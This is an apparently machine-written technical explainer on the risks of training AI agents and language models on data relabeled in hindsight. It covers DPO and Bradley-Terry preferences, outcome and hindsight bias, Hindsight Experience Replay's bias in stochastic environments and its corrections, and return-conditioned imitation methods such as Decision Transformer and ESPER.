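# Risks of training on preference pairs generated from hindsight relabeling

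## What hindsight training data is and how it becomes a preference

In hindsight relabeling, a developer or program makes training data for an AI system by taking the record of a finished attempt and changing its goal, label or score based on how the attempt ended. Developers do this because agents that learn by trial often fail, and they learn little from a failed attempt about the goal they missed. The same record can become an example of success at a different goal, the losing half of a comparison, or the first draft of a corrected attempt. The problem is that relabeling uses the ending, which the agent didn't know when it acted and won't know in future attempts.

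A *policy* is the rule, here usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A language model is a policy whose actions are pieces of text. A *trajectory* is the full record of the observations, reasoning, actions and results in one attempt. A *reward* is a number that scores an action or a whole trajectory, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) normally aims for a high average reward across possible chance outcomes. Many current methods replace the number with a *preference pair*, which consists of two responses or trajectories and a label marking the one to prefer in training. *Foresight information* is what the agent could know at the moment it acted. *Privileged information* is used to produce the training signal but is unavailable to the trained model when it acts.

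### From a comparison to a trained policy

A label on a pair is a yes-or-no fact, while training needs a quantity to adjust. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which supposes that every response has a hidden reward and that a response wins more often the further ahead its reward is:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

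Here $x$ is the prompt or situation, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses, $\succ$ means "beats", $r$ is the hidden reward, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the rewards matters. If the rewards are equal, each response has a 50% chance of winning, and if one is higher by about 2.2, that response has a 90% chance. The formula can also be inverted to get the reward difference from the win rate. If a response wins a share $q$ of its comparisons, its reward must be higher by $\log(q/(1-q))$, the log-odds of winning.

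The older recipe fits a separate network to these hidden rewards and then uses reinforcement learning to raise the reward, with a penalty for drifting away from a reference policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed the separate network. Their starting point is that the penalised problem has an exact solution,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

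where $\pi^*$ is the best policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference policy (normally the model as it stood before this stage of training), $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, and $Z(x)$ the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless for text. But one can solve the equation for $r$ and put the result into the Bradley-Terry formula, and since $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses, it cancels. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimization, or DPO:

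$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[-\log\sigma(\beta\,m_\theta)\big],\qquad m_\theta=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data set $\mathcal{D}$, $y_w$ is the winner of a pair, $y_l$ is the loser, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy being trained, with parameters $\theta$. The margin $m_\theta$ measures how much more strongly that policy favours the winner over the loser than the reference policy does. For an agent, $y$ stands for all the actions in a trajectory. Each training step makes the winner more likely and the loser less likely, and the step is larger when the policy currently ranks the loser above the winner. A small $\beta$ lets the policy move far from the reference policy; Rafailov and colleagues use 0.1 by default and 0.5 for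 summarisation.

How far it travels is easy to work out for two responses. If the first wins a share $q$ of many comparisons, the loss is lowest where

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives the general form of this result. Under the Bradley-Terry model, DPO has the same optimum as maximising the log-odds of winning. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the exponent $1/\beta$ is ten.

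### Four ways of making the data afterwards

The loss takes a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected response, regardless of where they came from. Hindsight can enter the data at several points.

One thing hindsight can relabel is the goal. If an agent asked to find a cheap flight to Rome finds one to Milan instead, the developer can relabel the run as a good response to a request for a cheap flight to Milan. The idea goes back to Hindsight Experience Replay, a 2017 algorithm for agents whose goals were points in a numerical space. Relabeling takes more work for language agents. *AgentHER* (2026) explains that the method must determine what a messy series of tool calls achieved and then write a plain-language instruction that the trajectory satisfies. The relabeled run can then serve as the preferred response to the new instruction.

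Ranking by outcome leaves the goal and trajectory unchanged and uses hindsight only to assign the label. Two attempts at the same task form a pair, and the successful one is preferred. *AgentHER* cites ETO, a 2024 method that applies DPO to matched successes and failures in this way.

A developer can also rewrite the trajectory. ECHO, a 2025 framework also described in *AgentHER*, lets a language agent use a scratchpad to rewrite both the goal and the intermediate steps of a past attempt. ECHO uses prompting and doesn't change the model's weights, but the same kind of edit directly produces a preference pair, with the rewritten version as the winner and the original as the loser.

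The remaining route uses a privileged teacher. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) describes the common version, on-policy self-distillation, in which teacher and student are the same network with different inputs. The student attempts the task unaided. The teacher receives that attempt plus extra information, such as a reference solution or an account of how the attempt failed, and assigns its own probabilities to every token (word fragment) the student wrote. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. This method needs no preference pair or second model, and it provides a training signal for every token, whereas an outcome label provides one per attempt. It also trains the student to match probabilities that depend on information the student doesn't have.

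### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

Anyone who ranks or rewrites a finished attempt already knows how it turned out. Psychologists have studied people in this position for fifty years, and they distinguish hindsight bias, which makes a known outcome look more predictable than it was, from outcome bias, which makes a decision look better or worse because of its result, even when the odds are not in dispute.

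*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, reports the founding experiments on hindsight bias. Students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the British campaign of 1814 against the Gurkhas of Nepal, and assigned probabilities to four possible endings. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence presenting one of the endings as true, so three of those four groups received a false report. Among English-speaking students, those told no ending put the probability of a British victory at 33.8%, while those told that the British had won put it at 57.2%. In all 24 comparisons across the events, students who were told an ending gave it a higher probability than those who were not, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Asking students to answer as they would have without knowing the ending hardly helped, as the probabilities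 they gave it were still 9.2 points too high.

Attempts to replicate this have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists three. Chen and colleagues found the effect in 2021 with 890 participants, using the version that instructs participants to disregard the outcome. The other two attempts, including a preregistered 2025 study, failed to replicate it. The effect is well known, but these results make its size less certain.

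In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) stated the odds to keep outcomes from changing raters' estimates of the risk. In one case, a physician recommends a bypass operation that relieves pain and adds five years of life expectancy but kills 8% of patients. Twenty students rated the quality of the physician's thinking on a scale from −3 to 3. The average was 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. The experimenters asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but their ratings still showed the bias. An experiment with money, settled by a fair roulette wheel, gave a similar result on a scale from −30 to 30. A man's choice to turn down a sure $200 for an 80% chance of $300 was rated 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. Taking the sure $200 was rated 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

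The evidence for outcome bias is stronger. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the first experiment in a preregistered study of 692 participants and found that outcomes affect how people rate the quality of a decision. People also show this bias when they judge machines. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) found in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* that users lost more trust in an automated aid after a wrong recommendation when their own final answer was also wrong.

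A program that always marks the successful attempt as the winner introduces outcome bias, even though it doesn't misjudge any probability. Hindsight bias requires a judge who estimates what the agent should have foreseen, so it is a greater risk in rewriting than in ranking. It may also affect a language model that rescores actions after seeing their results.

### Luck that averages out

Outcomes are still useful in training, because a training set is a series of similar decisions. Baron and Hershey themselves point out that outcomes over such a series give information about the odds, much as repeated draws do about an unfamiliar deck of cards.

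Suppose decision A succeeds in 60% of attempts and decision B in 40%. For each preference pair, a developer runs both decisions once and drops the pair if the outcomes match. A succeeds while B fails with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and the reverse happens with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. A therefore wins 0.36/0.52, or 69%, of the remaining pairs. Nearly a third of the labels favour the worse decision, but they do no lasting harm because most labels favour A, and the majority becomes more reliable as pairs are added. After 100 decisive comparisons, the chance that A has won half or fewer is below one in ten thousand.

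The better decision wins more often whatever the success rates $p$ and $q$, because the two kinds of decisive pair differ in probability by $p(1-q)-q(1-p)=p-q$. The Bradley-Terry model fits such data exactly, with the log-odds of success as the hidden reward. DPO at $\beta=0.1$ would multiply the odds of choosing A over B by $2.25^{10}$, about 3,300. That is a drastic response to a modest difference, but a policy that only needs to succeed as often as possible should choose A every time anyway. The argument assumes that both decisions are made in the same situation, that every run has the same chance of entering the data, and that all successes are worth the same.

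### A gamble that wins nine comparisons in ten

Dropping the last of these assumptions is enough to produce an error that no amount of data removes. Suppose one action always yields a reward of 1, while another yields 2 with probability 0.9 and −100 with probability 0.1. The second action averages 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 100 = −8.2, so it is much worse. But it wins 90% of the pairs, because 2 is more than 1, and each loss of 100 counts as only one lost pair.

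Under the Bradley-Terry model, the 90% implies that the gamble's reward is $\log 9$ higher than the sure payment's. At the minimum of its loss, DPO with $\beta=0.1$ multiplies the odds of gambling by $9^{10}$, roughly 3.5 billion. A model that initially chose the sure payment 999 times in 1,000 would then gamble at odds of about 3.5 million to one. Real training runs stop before that minimum, but training on more pairs only brings them closer to it.

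A pair records which option did better but not by how much. If the possible loss falls from 100 to 5, the gamble becomes the better choice, with an average of 1.3, but the labels don't change. No method that uses only the labels can distinguish the two cases. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves this in general for hidden context, meaning anything, including luck, that affects a comparison but is missing from the inputs of the learned reward. It shows that Bradley-Terry training ranks options by how often they win against the others, and that comparisons alone cannot in general identify the average. The ranking by wins and the ranking by average agree if the deviations from the average are independent and follow the same, reasonably ordinary distribution for every option. A sure payment and a gamble with a rare, large loss are far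 from meeting that condition.

A gentler loss makes the policy shift less towards the gamble but does not change the direction of the shift. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), DPO tends to overfit when preferences are deterministic. This is because the log-odds are infinite if one side wins every comparison. Identity preference optimization (IPO) replaces the logistic loss with a squared one that has a fixed target margin. In the 2024 survey's version of IPO, with $\beta$ again at 0.1, the gamble's odds rise by a factor of about 55, compared with 3.5 billion under DPO.

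Training on the payoffs themselves moves the policy away from the gamble. A model trained to predict a numerical reward with squared error learns the average, which is −8.2 for the gamble and 1 for the alternative. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) applies this to pairs with a version of DPO that labels each pair with the size of the improvement and fits the policy's margin to that number. In the example, the gamble is ahead by 1 in nine pairs out of ten and behind by 101 in the tenth, an average of −9.2, so its odds fall to almost zero. The paper used about 25,000 response pairs for which people stated how much money an improvement was worth to them. On held-out pairs, a model trained on these amounts predicted them with 56% less squared error than ordinary DPO. Luck can still mislead the model, because in ten runs of the gamble there is a 35% chance that the loss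 never appears, and then the average also favours gambling. More runs correct this mistake, whereas with win counts they reinforce the preference for gambling.

Another way to avoid the problem is to base labels on regret, the amount by which each action lowers the expected return below the best available. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) compares preferences based on regret with preferences based on the rewards a trajectory collected. The gamble has a regret of 9.2 whether it wins or loses, so a regret label always favours the sure payment. However, whoever assigns that label has to know the odds. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge by either standard, but they collected their human preferences in a task without chance, and Baron and Hershey's students were influenced by the outcome even when they were shown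 the odds.

Lucky outcomes can also mislead a reward model when the risky action would lose most fair comparisons. *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Fang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a risky action ends well only 10% of the time and a safe one always gives a reward of 0. In the four labeled pairs, three of the five risky trajectories end well, far above the true rate. A standard Bradley-Terry reward model also spreads the credit for a win over every step, including the step of taking the risk. In almost half of 500 training runs, it overvalued the risky action even though it predicted every label correctly. The paper's method makes an action's reward depend on what followed it, then averages over the futures the action leads to, using frequencies estimated from a separate set of unlabeled trajectories. This consistently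 ranked the safe action first, but only because the unlabeled trajectories contain the bad endings at their true rate.

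## Hindsight Experience Replay in environments with chance

Giving a run a new goal can also remove bad endings from the data, because every run counts as a success when its goal is the place where it stopped. Robotics researchers encountered this problem first. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced an algorithm, HER, for agents that pursue many goals and get no feedback except success or failure.

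### Replaying a failed run with a new goal

HER repeats four steps:

1. Draw a goal and a starting state, and let the agent act until the run ends.
2. Store every step of the run in a memory called the replay buffer. Each record holds the state, the goal, the action, the reward and the next state.
3. Choose one or more states that the run did reach, and store the same steps again with each of these as the goal. Recompute the rewards to match.
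4. Draw random batches from the buffer and train on them, treating both kinds of record alike.

The training in step 4 is usually a form of Q-learning. The agent learns a value $Q(s,a,g)$, the total future reward it can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ while pursuing goal $g$, and then acts as well as possible. These values satisfy

$$Q(s,a,g)=\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[r(s',g)+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a',g)\Big]$$

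where $s'$ is the next state, $r$ the reward, and $\gamma$ a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Each update takes one stored step and moves the left side towards the right. It doesn't matter why the agent took the action or what it did afterwards. Andrychowicz and colleagues reason that the goal influences the agent's actions but not how the environment responds to them, so any stored step can be replayed with any goal.

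The first test in "Hindsight Experience Replay" (HER) is a puzzle with a row of $n$ bits. Each action flips one bit, and the agent has $n$ steps to turn a random starting row into a random target row. The reward is −1 at each step until the rows match. With 40 bits there are about a trillion possible rows, so an agent that begins by flipping bits at random will almost never reach the target. It therefore receives only rewards of −1, which give it no basis for preferring one action over another. Standard reinforcement learning is therefore bound to fail beyond 40 bits. The deep Q-network in the experiment solved the puzzle only up to 13 bits, while the same network with HER solved it up to 50.

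Suppose an agent with a row of four bits is aiming for 1111 and finishes by flipping the last bit of 0111, which leaves it at 0110. The attempt failed, but it shows how to get from 0111 to 0110. Relabeling the goal as 0110 changes the reward for that last step from −1 to 0. The network can learn from many such steps to flip whichever bits differ from the goal, and it can then reach rows it has never visited.

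The method also worked on a simulated robot arm that had to push a box, slide a puck or pick up a box. The underlying algorithm solved none of these tasks on its own, but solved all three almost perfectly with HER. Replay worked best with goals taken from later states in the same run, using four or eight of them for every original goal. With more than eight, performance fell because too little of the buffer still had the original goals. On a physical robot, the pick-and-place policy succeeded in two of five trials, and in all five after it was retrained with small random errors in its observations.

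### A random jump that looks like skill

Several of the same researchers soon pointed out a weakness in HER. *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (Plappert, Andrychowicz et al., 2018) describes an action that takes the agent to a random state and ends the run. HER can make any state the agent lands in the goal, so the action seems perfect in hindsight. *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL* (Blier and Ollivier, 2021) turns this example into a proof. It starts from any environment with a finite number of states and adds one action, which moves the agent to a state chosen uniformly at random and freezes it there for the rest of the run.

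For example, an agent might make 1,000 jumps in an environment with ten states, with the original goals spread evenly and one update per jump. Half the updates keep the original goal. About 50 of these 500 have state 3 as the goal, and the jump lands there in about 5 of them. The other 500 updates use the landing place as the goal. About 50 of these also have state 3 as the goal, and all of them succeed. The agent therefore trains on about 100 jumps with state 3 as the goal, and about 55 of them succeed, although the true chance of success is 10%.

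With $S$ states and a relabeled share $h$, the success rate in the data is $(1-h)/S+h$. Blier and Ollivier relabel 80% of updates in their experiments, which would give a success rate of 82% here. Collecting more jumps doesn't lower this rate, because the relabeled share stays the same. The relabeled records contain no failures to reach state 3, because a jump that lands in another state is stored in the buffer as a success at reaching that state.

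An inflated value does harm only if it changes the ranking of actions, and here it can. Suppose the agent has a more careful action for reaching state 3, which it tries only when state 3 is the goal. The action works 30% of the time and otherwise leaves the agent in an eleventh state that is never an original goal. Out of 100 tries, 50 updates keep the original goal, and 15 of them succeed. Of the 50 relabeled updates, 15 have state 3 as the goal and succeed, while 35 have the eleventh state as the goal. The action therefore succeeds in 30 of the 65 updates with state 3 as the goal, or 46%. The jump's rate is 55%, so the agent would choose it over an action that is three times as likely to work.

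Blier and Ollivier's Theorem 1 covers the general case, assuming that the agent keeps trying every action and visiting every state. If HER's values converge under these conditions, the value of the jump is too high in every unfrozen state and for every goal. The true value depends on the chance $1/S$ of landing on the goal, but HER instead uses the share of successes in its own records, which is always larger. Blier and Ollivier compare this error to the hindsight bias in Fischhoff's experiments, where people who knew an outcome thought it had been more likely than people who didn't.

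Schramm, Granados and colleagues (2022), in *USHER*, give a formula for the distortion. Leaving out the original goal and the number of steps remaining, it is

$$P(s'\mid s,a,g)=\frac{P(g\mid s')}{P(g\mid s,a)}\,P(s'\mid s,a)$$

where $g$ is now a goal that HER picked from later in the run. The left side is how often the next state $s'$ appears among records with that goal, and the last factor is how often it really follows the action. The fraction is above 1 for next states that make the goal easier to reach. In the ten-state example it is 1/0.1 = 10 for landing on the goal, which turns a 10% chance into a certainty. This is where the argument for replaying any step with any goal fails. The goal doesn't influence what the environment does, but HER chooses the goal after seeing what the environment did.

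The problem disappears in environments without chance. If the state and action allow only one next state, knowing that state adds nothing, so the fraction in the formula is 1. Blier and Ollivier's Theorem 2 states that HER is unbiased in a deterministic environment where the agent can reach every state from every other and keeps trying every action. Relabeling still changes how often the agent trains on each combination of state, action and goal, but each update has the right target. The agent's own random choices later in the run don't cause bias either. They affect which goal HER picks, but the update assumes the best next action whatever the agent did.

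The theorem is limited in practice because a neural network can generalise poorly even from a correct target. *Bias-Reduced Hindsight Experience Replay with Virtual Goal Prioritization* (Manela and Biess, 2019) describes a robot that should push a box but never touches it. The box stays where it was, HER makes that position the goal, and doing nothing earns the reward for success. The record is accurate for that goal, but a network may also learn to do nothing when the goal requires a push. The paper proposes deleting any relabeled step whose new goal the agent had already achieved before acting.

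Blier and Ollivier also tested the jump in practice. Their agent moves through a four-dimensional space that wraps around at the edges, and every move includes a little random noise. With the jump available, HER failed to learn, while Q-learning without relabeling succeeded. Without the jump, HER learned faster than the other methods despite the noise. So HER can learn in a stochastic environment, but it failed when the agent could choose an action that gave up control for a random result.

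### Changing the rewards or the weights

Before the proof, Lanka and Wu (2018) proposed a correction in *ARCHER*. They argue that HER treats a replayed action as if the agent would have chosen it for the new goal, when it often wouldn't have. They multiply real and hindsight rewards by separate weights so that the hindsight rewards are higher. For example, if each step short of the goal earns a reward of −1 in a relabeled run, it might earn −2 in a real one. They tested this on two simulated tasks, in which an arm reaches for a target or flicks a spinner into position. ARCHER learned faster than plain HER, although HER sometimes caught up, and reversing the weights slowed learning. The method adds two settings to choose.

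This addresses the agent's choice of action, not luck in the environment, and neither task had anything like the random jump. In the ten-state example, it would make the problem worse by widening the jump's lead over the careful action. With a reward of 1 for success, the jump averages 0.55 and the careful action 0.46. Doubling the hindsight rewards raises these averages to 1.05 and 0.69.

Blier and Ollivier's own method, δ-DQN, avoids the bias by crediting the agent directly for the state it is in and drawing all other goals independently of what happened. It learned the task with the jump, but its updates vary a lot. It failed on a simulated box-pushing task that HER solves easily, and on the wrap-around space when that had more than about 15 dimensions.

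USHER, the method of Schramm and colleagues, keeps the relabeled goals and corrects for them with importance sampling, which gives less weight to records that the sampling made too common. It draws a share $u$ of the goals at random and the rest from later in the run, and weights each record by

$$W=\frac{P(g\mid s,a)}{u\,P(g\mid s,a)+(1-u)\,P(g\mid s')}$$

In the ten-state example, $u$ is 0.5. A successful jump gets a weight of 0.1/(0.05 + 0.5), about 0.18, and an unsuccessful one gets 0.1/0.05 = 2. The 55 successes then count as 10 and the 45 failures as 90, which restores the true success rate of 10%.

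A real agent doesn't know these probabilities, so USHER trains a network to predict which goals a run will go on to reach. Each update takes about 2.5 times as many network evaluations as in HER. Very large or small weights also make training unstable, so Schramm and colleagues limit them to a range. Performance was best when no weight could exceed about 1.3 or fall below about 0.77. With those limits, the estimate in the ten-state example would fall only from 55% to 42%. USHER still performed well in their tests, and when they allowed a wider range of weights, they found the leftover bias negligible in most environments. But when success is rare, as in the example, the limits can undo most of the correction.

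Schramm and colleagues describe HER's error as survivorship bias, because the relabeled data contain only the runs in which nothing went wrong on the way to the goal. In one test, a simulated car had to pass a traffic light. HER learned to run the red light, while USHER waited. In another, a small grid had a short path with a 75% chance of disabling the robot. HER took that path, and USHER took a longer, safe one. USHER also learned the task with the random jump.

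A simulated robot threw a ball at a target, with a 50% chance of wind. It hit the target 75% of the time after training with USHER and 55% after training with HER. A wheeled robot had to choose between a short route that was sometimes blocked and a longer one. In simulation, it nearly always succeeded with USHER, but with HER it succeeded about half the time and kept driving into the obstacle. The physical robot succeeded in six of ten trials with USHER and four of ten with HER, too few trials to tell the methods apart. On the standard robot-arm tasks, where there is little randomness to correct for, USHER matched HER.

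### Why HER still works for robots

Plappert and colleagues wrote that the bias could in theory make training impossible in an extremely stochastic environment, but that they had not noticed this in practice. Theorem 2 explains why. In a physics simulator, the same push on the same box normally has the same result, and many real robot tasks are nearly as predictable. For these tasks, the criticism matters little and the benefit of learning from failures is large.

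*Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies hindsight relabeling to vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce robot movements. The standard training method in its comparison, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), makes several attempts at one instruction and reinforces those that score above the group's average, so it has nothing to reinforce when every attempt fails.

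When fewer than 80% of the runs in a group succeed, the new method picks a failed run and gives a vision-language model the video and a list of the objects in the scene. If the robot was supposed to put a green container in a bowl but put the tape there instead, the model might write "put the tape in the bowl". It can also answer that nothing meaningful happened. The model then labels every run in the group as "success", "failure" or "unsure" on the new instruction.

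The method needed about a fifth as many attempts as GRPO to reach the same performance on simulated tasks whose instructions differed from those in the demonstrations. On a real robot arm, its success rate rose from 0% to 56% over 160 attempts, compared with 22% for GRPO, though this was one task with one training run per method. The content of the labels matters, since random rewards helped little and shuffling the new instructions among groups reduced success at closing a microwave from 94% to 0%. A baseline that only imitated relabeled runs did far worse than GRPO.

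Scoring the whole group also reduces the bias from luck, although Xu and colleagues do it because GRPO needs comparable rewards within a group. For example, given eight random jumps among ten states, HER would relabel each jump with the state where it landed and record eight successes. If all eight jumps instead share one goal, the state where one failed jump landed, that jump is certain to succeed and each of the others has a 10% chance. The expected success rate is (1 + 7 × 0.1)/8, or about 21%. This is still about twice the true rate, but much closer to it than 100%, and larger groups would bring it closer still.

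The method's explicit correction instead accounts for the robot acting on one instruction and then training on another. Each step needs a weight based on the ratio of the action's probability under the new instruction to its probability under the original. The exact weight is the product of these ratios over all steps so far, but its median was about two trillionths, so Xu and colleagues use only the current step's ratio and accept some bias. Labeling is also slow, taking about 155 seconds per training step on eight high-end graphics processors, and wrong or vague labels add noise.

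### Web pages, users and markets

The defence of HER depends on how far the agent's observation and action determine what happens next. A copy of a website that resets before each attempt can come close to a physics simulator in this respect, but on a live site other customers buy the last room and prices change between clicks. Facts that the agent can't see have the same effect as chance. If a hotel search succeeds because someone has just cancelled a booking, the relabeled record presents the agent's steps as a way to find a room in a full city. This is a concern for relabeling language-agent runs, which often depend on such outside events.

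Conversations with users are even less predictable, since the same message can persuade one person and annoy another. Markets are most like the random jump. If an agent buys a share that doubles in a month, the relabeled instruction is "double this money in a month". Similar purchases that lost money go into the data under other instructions, so the examples under this one don't show how rarely such a purchase works. A developer can rerun an action many times on a copied website and count the failures, but can't rerun last month's market.

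USHER's guarantee doesn't cover these cases either, because its proof assumes that the agent sees everything that affects what happens next. The throwing task broke this assumption, since the wind stayed fixed during each run and the robot couldn't observe it. USHER still beat HER on that task, but it underestimated its own reward.

*OGBench* (2024), a standard benchmark for agents that learn to reach goals from a fixed set of recorded runs, has since included this kind of luck. *Flow-Based Single-Step Completion for Efficient and Expressive Policy Learning* (2025) explains that one of its mazes has black holes that send the agent to a randomly chosen exit, and one exit is a dead end. In one version of this maze, the agent is a small point that must combine short recorded runs into longer routes, and the six methods in *OGBench* reached between 4% and 44% of their goals. Skill at long routes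 evidently didn't help with luck, since the method that reached 44% had scored 0% in a giant maze without black holes, while the only method to succeed in the giant maze, with 50%, reached 9% in the black-hole maze. More recently, *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the black-hole maze to test whether its method resists "lucky sample bias".

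## Imitating past successes that were partly luck

HER estimates the value of each action, but a simpler family of methods only imitates past runs. A network learns to predict the agent's action from the situation and the *return*, which is the total reward from that point to the end of the run. A developer then enters a high return, and the network picks the actions that usually came before similar returns. This is hindsight relabeling with a score in place of a goal, because nobody knows the return until the run is over.

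The best-known version is the Decision Transformer of 2021. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes it, a GPT-style model processes each run as a sequence of returns, states and actions. When the model is used, the requested return falls by each reward the agent collects. The method is popular because predicting recorded actions is more stable than ordinary reinforcement learning.

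Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, work out what such a network learns from unlimited data:

$$\pi(a\mid s,g)=\beta(a\mid s)\,\frac{P(g\mid s,a)}{P(g\mid s)}$$

Here $g$ is the requested return and $\beta$ is the policy that produced the runs. The fraction compares how often that return followed action $a$ in state $s$ with how often it followed state $s$ overall. An action therefore becomes more likely if it led to exactly the requested return more often than average, whatever its other outcomes were.

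### A gambling environment with three actions

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows what goes wrong in an environment where the agent makes a single choice among three actions. A large gamble gives a reward of 5 or −15 with equal chance, averaging −5. A small gamble gives 1 or −6 with equal chance, averaging −2.5. The third action always gives 1, so it is the best. The policy that collects the data picks each action a third of the time.

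Out of 600 runs, 200 use the small gamble, and about 100 of those end with a return of 1. All 200 runs with the safe action also end with 1. If a developer requests a return of 1, the network therefore takes the small gamble a third of the time, and its average return is (1/3) × (−2.5) + (2/3) × 1 = −0.17. More data doesn't help, because six million runs would have the same proportions. The runs in which the small gamble lost are still in the data, but they only affect what the network does when someone requests −6.

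Requesting a higher return makes the result worse. Only the large gamble has ever returned 5, so a request for 5 makes the network choose it every time, for an average of −5, compared with −2.17 for choosing at random. No other request averages more than −0.17.

The network does get better at producing the requested number. Requesting a return of exactly 1 raises its frequency from 50% under random choice to 83%. Requesting 5 raises the frequency of that return from 17% to 50%, but it raises the frequency of −15 just as much. The training signal for one request omits how much is lost when the gamble fails, as do preference pairs that only count wins.

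*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gives a more extreme example, in which one action has a 1% chance of a return of 100 and another always returns 10. A model asked for a return of 100 chooses the first action, which returns only 1 on average.

### When a requested outcome can be reached reliably

Paster and colleagues' Theorem 2.1 states exactly when this kind of imitation is reliable. Let $I(\tau)$ be any fact about a finished trajectory $\tau$, such as its return or its last state, and let $z$ be a value of it that occurs in the data. A network that has learned the frequencies in the data perfectly will achieve $z$ every time if and only if

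$$p(s_t\mid s_0,a_0,\dots,a_{t-1})=p(s_t\mid s_0,a_0,\dots,a_{t-1},\,I(\tau)=z)$$

The left side is how often state $s_t$ follows the earlier states and actions across all runs. The right side is the same frequency in only the runs that ended with $z$. Selecting the runs with the requested outcome must not change how the environment appears to behave. The small gamble fails this test because it wins half the time in the full data but always wins in the runs that returned 1. USHER's weights correct the same kind of distortion in goal relabeling.

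In a deterministic environment, the earlier states and actions determine what comes next, so the condition always holds. Paster and colleagues think the problem went unnoticed for so long because the standard tests for these methods were Atari games and simulated robots, which have little or no randomness.

The theorem doesn't say how much harm a small amount of chance does, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a limit. They assume that each step has its usual result except with probability at most $\epsilon$, that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the requested return falls as rewards come in. If at least a share $\alpha$ of the recorded runs from each starting state achieved the requested return, then over $H$ steps

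$$\text{requested return}-\text{average return achieved}\;\le\;\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2$$

For a one-step task with $\epsilon=0.01$, requesting a return that half the runs achieved gives a shortfall of at most 0.04. If only 1% of runs achieved it, the limit is 1.02, which guarantees nothing because it is larger than the whole range of possible returns. This is a problem for anyone who requests the best return in the data, because that return is usually rare.

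Rare returns are also a problem in deterministic environments. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe one in which the better first action stands out only in runs with a very high return. For a task of $H$ steps, the network needs on the order of $10^{H/2}$ runs to learn that action, or about ten billion for 20 steps. Q-learning avoids this problem because it can combine single steps from different runs.

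### Labeling runs with an average return

Paster and colleagues propose a correction called ESPER, which labels each run with the average return of similar runs. These runs have to be similar in how the agent behaved, not in how lucky it was.

In the first phase, one network sorts the runs into clusters. A second network predicts the agent's next action from the current state and the cluster, and a third predicts the environment's next state from the history and the cluster. Training rewards the sorting network when its clusters help to predict actions and penalises it when they help to predict next states. A cluster of winning gambles would reveal the result in advance, so the penalty discourages it. Without the reward for predicting actions, the sorting network could avoid every penalty by putting all the runs in one cluster.

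The second phase estimates the average return of each cluster. The third trains an ordinary return-conditioned network on these averages instead of the individual returns. In the gambling environment, a good clustering gives each action its own cluster. Every small gamble is then labeled −2.5, whether it won or lost, so a request for a return of 1 produces only the safe action.

Paster and colleagues compared ESPER with the Decision Transformer and with CQL, which estimates action values from recorded data. They tested the methods in the gambling environment, the number puzzle 2048, and Connect Four against an opponent that has a 20% chance of not placing a tile in the rightmost column. The best possible average score in each is 1, and the scores are averages over three training runs.

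| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The Decision Transformer's gambling score had a standard deviation of 0.24 across training runs, so it is consistent with the predicted −0.17. CQL handled the gamble perfectly but did worse than the Decision Transformer at Connect Four, so estimating values doesn't guarantee a better result. ESPER's lead over CQL at 2048 is less certain because there were only three runs, with standard deviations of 0.06 and 0.09.

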